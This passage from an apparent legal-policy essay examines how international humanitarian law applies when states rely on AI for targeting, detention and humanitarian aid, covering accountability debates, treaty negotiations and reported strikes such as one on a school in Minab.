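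1. Gather information about civilians who will be nearby at the time, such as the night shift and the residents of the flats next door.
2. Gather information about civilian objects, including the flats themselves.
3. Gather information about the military advantage and assess it. If the enemy moved most of the shells yesterday, destroying the building would achieve much less.
4. Consider whether the information is good enough in the circumstances. Three-day-old images may not be, if a drone could take new ones within an hour.
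5. Work out the expected harm, say six deaths and damage to twenty flats.
6. Judge what level of harm would be excessive for an advantage of this kind.
7. Compare the expected harm with the advantage in the light of that judgment.
8. Refrain from launching the attack if the harm may be excessive.

Lewis and Sweeney do not say which of these tasks AI may execute, and Lewis had left much the same question open in 2020. But the list makes it easier to see that reliance on AI would be most troubling in judging whether harm is excessive. Software could plausibly help to locate civilians and estimate harm, because people can check those outputs against what they later find on the ground, but no later observation can show in the same way whether six deaths were excessive.

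The check on the quality of the information is probably the most important one for cognitive agency, because this is where a person decides whether to trust the software. Suppose the model predicts six deaths but does not show whether the figure accounts for the night shift. An officer who cannot find out has no sound basis for the later comparison, however carefully they make the value judgment.

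### Detention and the questions for states

The paper's other example is the Fourth Geneva Convention's rule that a state may intern protected foreign civilians in its territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". Officials have to define what counts as a threat to security, establish who is protected under the provision, and gather information about them. They must then determine whether a particular person belongs to a group that aims to cause disturbances, is engaged in spying or sabotage, or otherwise seriously endangers the state's security. If they decide internment is absolutely necessary, a court or administrative board must reconsider the decision at least twice a year.

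This example raises two difficulties that are less obvious in a single strike. The convention does not define a threat to security, so officials need a definition before they can sensibly use software to look for threats. A model trained on earlier detentions could reproduce whatever definition earlier officials used, good or bad. The duty also recurs, and a reviewer who lets a year-old risk score stand at each review has not reconsidered the detention.

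Lewis and Sweeney end by asking states whether the people responsible for a particular obligation may rely on AI to perform any of its cognitive tasks and, if so, in what circumstances and on what conditions those people can still exercise cognitive agency. They expect a wide range of answers. Some states might reserve every task for humans working without AI, while others might permit extensive reliance subject to conditions. A state might also answer differently for different obligations and be stricter about those that require value judgments.

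PILAC took the framework to governments the following month, at a workshop attended by more than 90 diplomats at Egypt's mission to the United Nations in New York on 28 February. Harvard Law School reported that Lewis and Modirzadeh drew extensively on the paper there. Public answers from the diplomats' governments would be much better evidence than silence, because a state that says which tasks it reserves for humans has taken a position on the law.

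### Facial recognition at an aid site

In *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (July 2026), Lewis and Taha Wiheba, a program fellow at PILAC, extended the framework beyond attacks and detention to states' own humanitarian work. They found relatively few public examples of states relying extensively on AI for this work. They wanted officials to form views before pressure to adopt the technology left little time for thought.

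Lewis and Wiheba assume the premise that Lewis and Sweeney had defended as arguable. Their definition of "conscientious" is also slightly stricter, since the responsible person must now be aware of the *content* of the obligation. They set out five considerations and apply them to two imagined cases. In one, a model forecasts food shortages and suggests relief routes. In the other, officials propose facial recognition at sites that distribute aid to displaced civilians, because some people are reportedly receiving aid twice and others none. The software compares each face with a database of people registered for relief and returns a match, a non-match or an uncertain result, which an official reviews.

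The officials begin by identifying the legal obligations and the humanitarian purpose. IHL requires relief without "adverse distinction", so they must not discriminate unlawfully between people in need. The purpose is to get aid to those people, and a system that reduces fraud but turns away hungry families would not achieve it.

They then list the cognitive tasks, which include identifying who is in need, deciding who is eligible, assessing whether an exclusion would be discriminatory and judging whether the safeguards are adequate. Facial recognition can help with only a small part of these tasks, because a match shows that someone is registered and a non-match does not show that someone has no need.

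The role that AI would actually play also matters. In the relief-route case, Lewis and Wiheba distinguish between treating an output as background information, as a presumptive recommendation and as a decisive assessment. The same distinction is useful at the aid site. A non-match might lead an official to ask for other proof of identity, or it might in practice mean that the person is turned away, whatever the written procedure says.

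Officials then consider how relying on the software would affect the tasks and the purpose of the activity. The software might speed up distribution and prevent duplicate payments. But it might also make more errors for some groups than for others, and the database might omit people who never had a chance to register. Someone could also later use the face scans for surveillance, detention or targeting.

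Finally, they ask whether a legally responsible human could still exercise sufficient cognitive agency. The official has to understand the software's limits, recognise when a non-match should not lead to exclusion, and take responsibility for the decision. Whether the official can do this depends as much on staffing as on software. If a site serves 10,000 registered people a day and the system fails to recognise 1 per cent of them, 100 people need a review. At five minutes each, the reviews would take one official more than eight hours. If the official has only an hour, each person gets 36 seconds, and the official could easily end up approving the system's results without checking them.

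Lewis and Wiheba deliberately avoid a general verdict on such systems because the answer depends on the obligation, the tool and the setting. They also do not say how much time or understanding is "sufficient", so a government that allowed 36 seconds for each review could still claim to satisfy the test.

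## Where other lawyers disagree, and what would settle it

Lewis's framework requires a human who carries out the obligation and can answer for it. Some lawyers think this concern is overstated, because a state remains responsible however little its people did. Others doubt that involving a human achieves much, because someone can approve every strike and still have almost no influence over whom the weapons kill.

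### Can attribution to a state fail?

Lewis and Sweeney warned that a responsibility gap might open if a state relied solely on an AI system whose behaviour nobody could ascribe to a person with legal capacity. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from a similar premise. The International Law Commission's rules refer throughout to human beings, persons and agents, and Boutin infers that some human conduct must have helped to cause the breach. Whose conduct that is depends on the system:

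- An operator who uses image recognition as an aid, and can also see the target, supplies the relevant conduct.
- An air-defence gun that fires by itself once activated leaves its operator little time to object. The conduct that counts is the decision to deploy the gun and set its limits.
- Software may recommend targets faster than anyone can check them. The operator's approval then means little, and the decision to adopt the software matters more.
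- A future system might evolve beyond human control, and its link to any person could be too weak.

For the future system, Boutin suggests that lawyers could treat the AI as an agent under the state's direction. But Boutin dislikes the implication that software has legal personality and would rather preserve the human role. Boutin concludes that states face no responsibility gap.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, thinks that even the future system is no exception. On this view, looking for a human cause is a mistake, because the commission based attribution on legal criteria and "not on the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". Soldiers act for the state when they perform its functions, which include launching attacks, so it makes no difference whether the soldier or the software caused the missile to hit a bus. Gaeta also finds it inconsistent to treat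 these systems differently from an air-defence gun. If deciding to deploy the gun is a sufficient link, it is hard to see why deciding to deploy something more autonomous is not.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, tests the point with a hypothetical case set at a military base near a front line. Villagers fleeing an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, approach the base and don't heed its warnings. In one version, a fully autonomous gun fires at them. The state is responsible because its commander chose to use a weapon that did not properly verify its targets.

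In the other version, the gun only flags the villagers, human sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander approves the attack. Pacholska thinks the state may not be responsible here, because an honest and reasonable mistake arguably breaches no rule if the commander took every feasible precaution. This reasoning does not depend on the use of AI. Two decisions give it modest support. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission looked for an intention to target civilians, or other unlawful conduct, when it considered damage from shelling. In 2017 the UK High Court described the rule of distinction as a ban on intentional attacks. Gaeta disagrees, including in the 2023 introduction written with Bo.

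There seems to be no gap in attribution, since somebody has to field a weapon and that person will nearly always act for the state. The missing human assessment is then evidence of a breach, as with the drone that could not tell a rifle from a spade, so Lewis and Sweeney's warning is better understood as one about compliance. The question about honest mistakes is still open. Settling it would take a ruling in a dispute between states, or clear statements from many more governments.

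### Harm that nobody intended

A finding against a state does not send anyone to prison. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous vessel that patrols for enemy warships and torpedoes a cruise ship. A war crime requires someone to have acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly, and in this case perhaps nobody did. Crootof does not want to ban these weapons, partly because they may prove more humane than soldiers.

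The proposed solution comes from tort law, the domestic law that requires people to compensate those they injure. Modern tort law developed when industrial machinery began to injure large numbers of strangers by accident. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of IHL for which the state is responsible. Crootof argues for strict liability, under which a state is liable even if it took care beforehand.

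This proposal is weakest where it is most needed, in cases of honest mistake. A war tort is a violation of IHL, so a state could argue, as Pacholska does, that an honest mistake does not violate IHL. In the 1990s, Michael Reisman proposed a broader duty, under which states would compensate civilians for unintended injuries whether or not anyone broke the law. That duty would fit what Lewis calls liability, which he distinguishes from responsibility. But states have shown little interest in such duties. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, and few have entered into force.

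Gaeta argues that the problem is narrower in criminal law because the relevant war crimes consist of directing or launching an attack, and the person who uses the weapon does that however the weapon then selects its target. A malfunction therefore matters only to the question of what the user knew or intended. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians, but the ICC's definitions are stricter. Gaeta argues that even under the stricter standard, someone who attacks with a weapon that has already hit the wrong targets could have intent.

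Kevin Jon Heller, an international criminal lawyer, doubts that autonomous weapons create a special problem. According to Bo's 2025 reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Heller argues that human mistakes already leave an accountability gap, because a soldier who honestly mistakes another vehicle for an enemy tank commits no crime. Heller thinks a new gap matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

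Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison properly. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in the next battle. Most military AI works with people, so their errors compound. Bo also fears what Elish called a moral crumple zone. In some aviation cases, the pilot remained the focus of blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

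Heller's test is fair, but applying it takes more than error rates. Suppose human teams carry out 1,000 strikes and hit the wrong people in 5 per cent of them. A new system halves the error rate but lets them carry out 5,000 strikes in the same period. Mistaken strikes rise from 50 to 125. If none of them involves criminal intent, the gap has grown even though targeting has become more accurate.

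Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to close the accountability gap by adapting two existing doctrines. Commanders can already be criminally responsible for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, so courts could treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate" that commanders have to test, monitor and override. Courts could also treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator", with programmers, procurement officers and commanders as its accessories.

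The model for accessory liability is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for knowingly contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this approach to a new treaty because governments are reluctant to accept new limits and renegotiation could weaken the existing treaties.

This proposal has a serious flaw, because both doctrines apply only if someone else committed a crime. Katanga helped armed men who meant to attack villagers, but Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent. If the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to prevent or the programmer to assist. Alessandra Spadaro summed up the objection in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. Lewis's premise that only humans carry out the law also supports the objection.

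The most useful part of the proposal is its lower standard of fault. States could adopt it directly by making it a crime to field a targeting system recklessly. Lewis instead asks armed forces to arrange each use so that a human can have the necessary intent and knowledge. His approach would make some trials easier, but it would not make carelessness a war crime. When Bo wrote in 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so judges had not had to choose between these views.

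### Does the law need new rules?

A crime of reckless fielding would require new law, and states have argued about new law on autonomous weapons for years. Lewis wrote about the deadlock in the GGE in *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons* (Just Security, 2020). In *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms* (2020), Lewis also discussed the deadlock and pointed out that most states' efforts concentrated on weapons, so detention, logistics and legal advice were rarely considered.

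Lewis proposed three "pathways" that states, international organisations and armed groups could follow:

- They can form positions on the main legal questions and publish them. A government could declare, for instance, whether its officers may rely on software to estimate civilian harm.
- They can act on their own conduct, perhaps by refusing to buy a system that keeps no usable records.
- They can respond to the conduct of others, for example by asking an ally to explain a strike.

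Lewis thinks each of these is arguably necessary, but none sufficient, to ensure that international law "is — or becomes — fit for purpose". The words "or becomes" allow for a treaty.

Campaigners want firmer limits. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June. The moratorium would last until states had ensured, among other things, that people have meaningful control over these systems and can explain and trace their outputs. Human Rights Watch has separately called for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

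The best argument for firm rules is that case-by-case tests let each armed force judge itself. British forces tested a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, and an army that chooses to complete targeting in minutes may claim that very few were feasible. Human Rights Watch answers that an army cannot create the time pressure itself and then use it as an excuse. This reading of existing law is persuasive, but some governments may reject it. A treaty could settle the question for the states that joined.

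A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover software that recommends targets to a person, so Human Rights Watch needs the separate moratorium.

Even the narrower treaty is some way off. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva to decide what should follow from the GGE's work. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition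 from Russia and the United States. The GGE will keep working on the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The deadlock that Lewis described in 2020 has therefore eased only slightly. A government can start on the three pathways without anyone's consent, whereas a single state can block the GGE. But the pathways are voluntary, and the governments that publish careful positions may not be the ones whose practice causes most concern.

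### Can law govern algorithmic warfare at all?

Gregor Noll, a scholar of international law based in Sweden, raised a more basic doubt in a 2019 chapter, *War by Algorithm: The End of Law?* One way to put it is that legal rules work through language, as people interpret them, argue about them and apply them to a situation. A targeting model instead turns data into scores, often too quickly for anyone to argue with the result. If the score in practice determines whom to attack, the rule of proportionality may have played no part in the decision.

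Lewis could reply from his premises that IHL binds the parties to a conflict and the people who act for them, and has never depended on a weapon's ability to understand the law. If people cannot perform their obligations while using a model in a particular way, they must not use it in that way. IHL therefore still applies to the use of a model that nobody can understand, just as it applies to the use of a rocket that nobody can aim.

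This reply works only if people still make a decision that matters. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that nominated suspected members of armed groups in Gaza as targets. Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, in many cases checking only that the target was male. Scharf and Bazzy put the system's reported accuracy at 90 per cent. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 names in an hour. About 18 of them would be wrong, and checking the target's sex would catch very few of these errors. An officer working this way would arguably not be exercising cognitive agency.

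An armed force could test part of this dispute during exercises by inserting known errors into an AI system's recommendations and counting how many its reviewers reject. If the reviewers approved nearly all the errors, the human decision that Lewis's reply relies on would be a formality.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's Claude model, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

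According to press reports citing US officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The table applies Lewis's tests to the strike. It does not represent Lewis's own view of it.

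| What the tests require | What is public |
|---|---|
| Whose forces carried out the strike | US officials have discussed its causes with reporters; the official findings are unpublished |
| What the attackers thought the building was, and how old their information was | Officials blame outdated intelligence; details await the findings |
| What the software produced, from which data and in which version | Officials and Palantir disagree about its role; details await the findings |
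| Who adopted the output, and what they checked | Awaits the findings |
| Whether anyone could have stopped the strike once doubts arose | Reports mention ignored warnings; details await the findings |
| What civilian harm and military advantage the attackers expected | Awaits the findings |

Some conclusions depend on few of the missing facts. If US forces launched the strike, it was an act of the United States, whether a person or Maven first picked out the building. If the officials are right about the causes, the United States probably breached its duty to take precautions, since replacing old intelligence and following up on warnings are ordinary ways to verify a target. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but customary law also requires feasible precautions.

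A criminal case would depend much more on the missing facts, especially those about the warnings. An officer who approved the strike after reading that the building was a school may have had the knowledge that a war crime requires, while one who never received the message probably did not. Investigators might learn from software logs how long a recommendation stayed on a screen, but they would also have to find out what the person looking at it had been told.

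Other governments do not have to wait for any of this to demand an explanation. They could start by asking who received the warnings and when.
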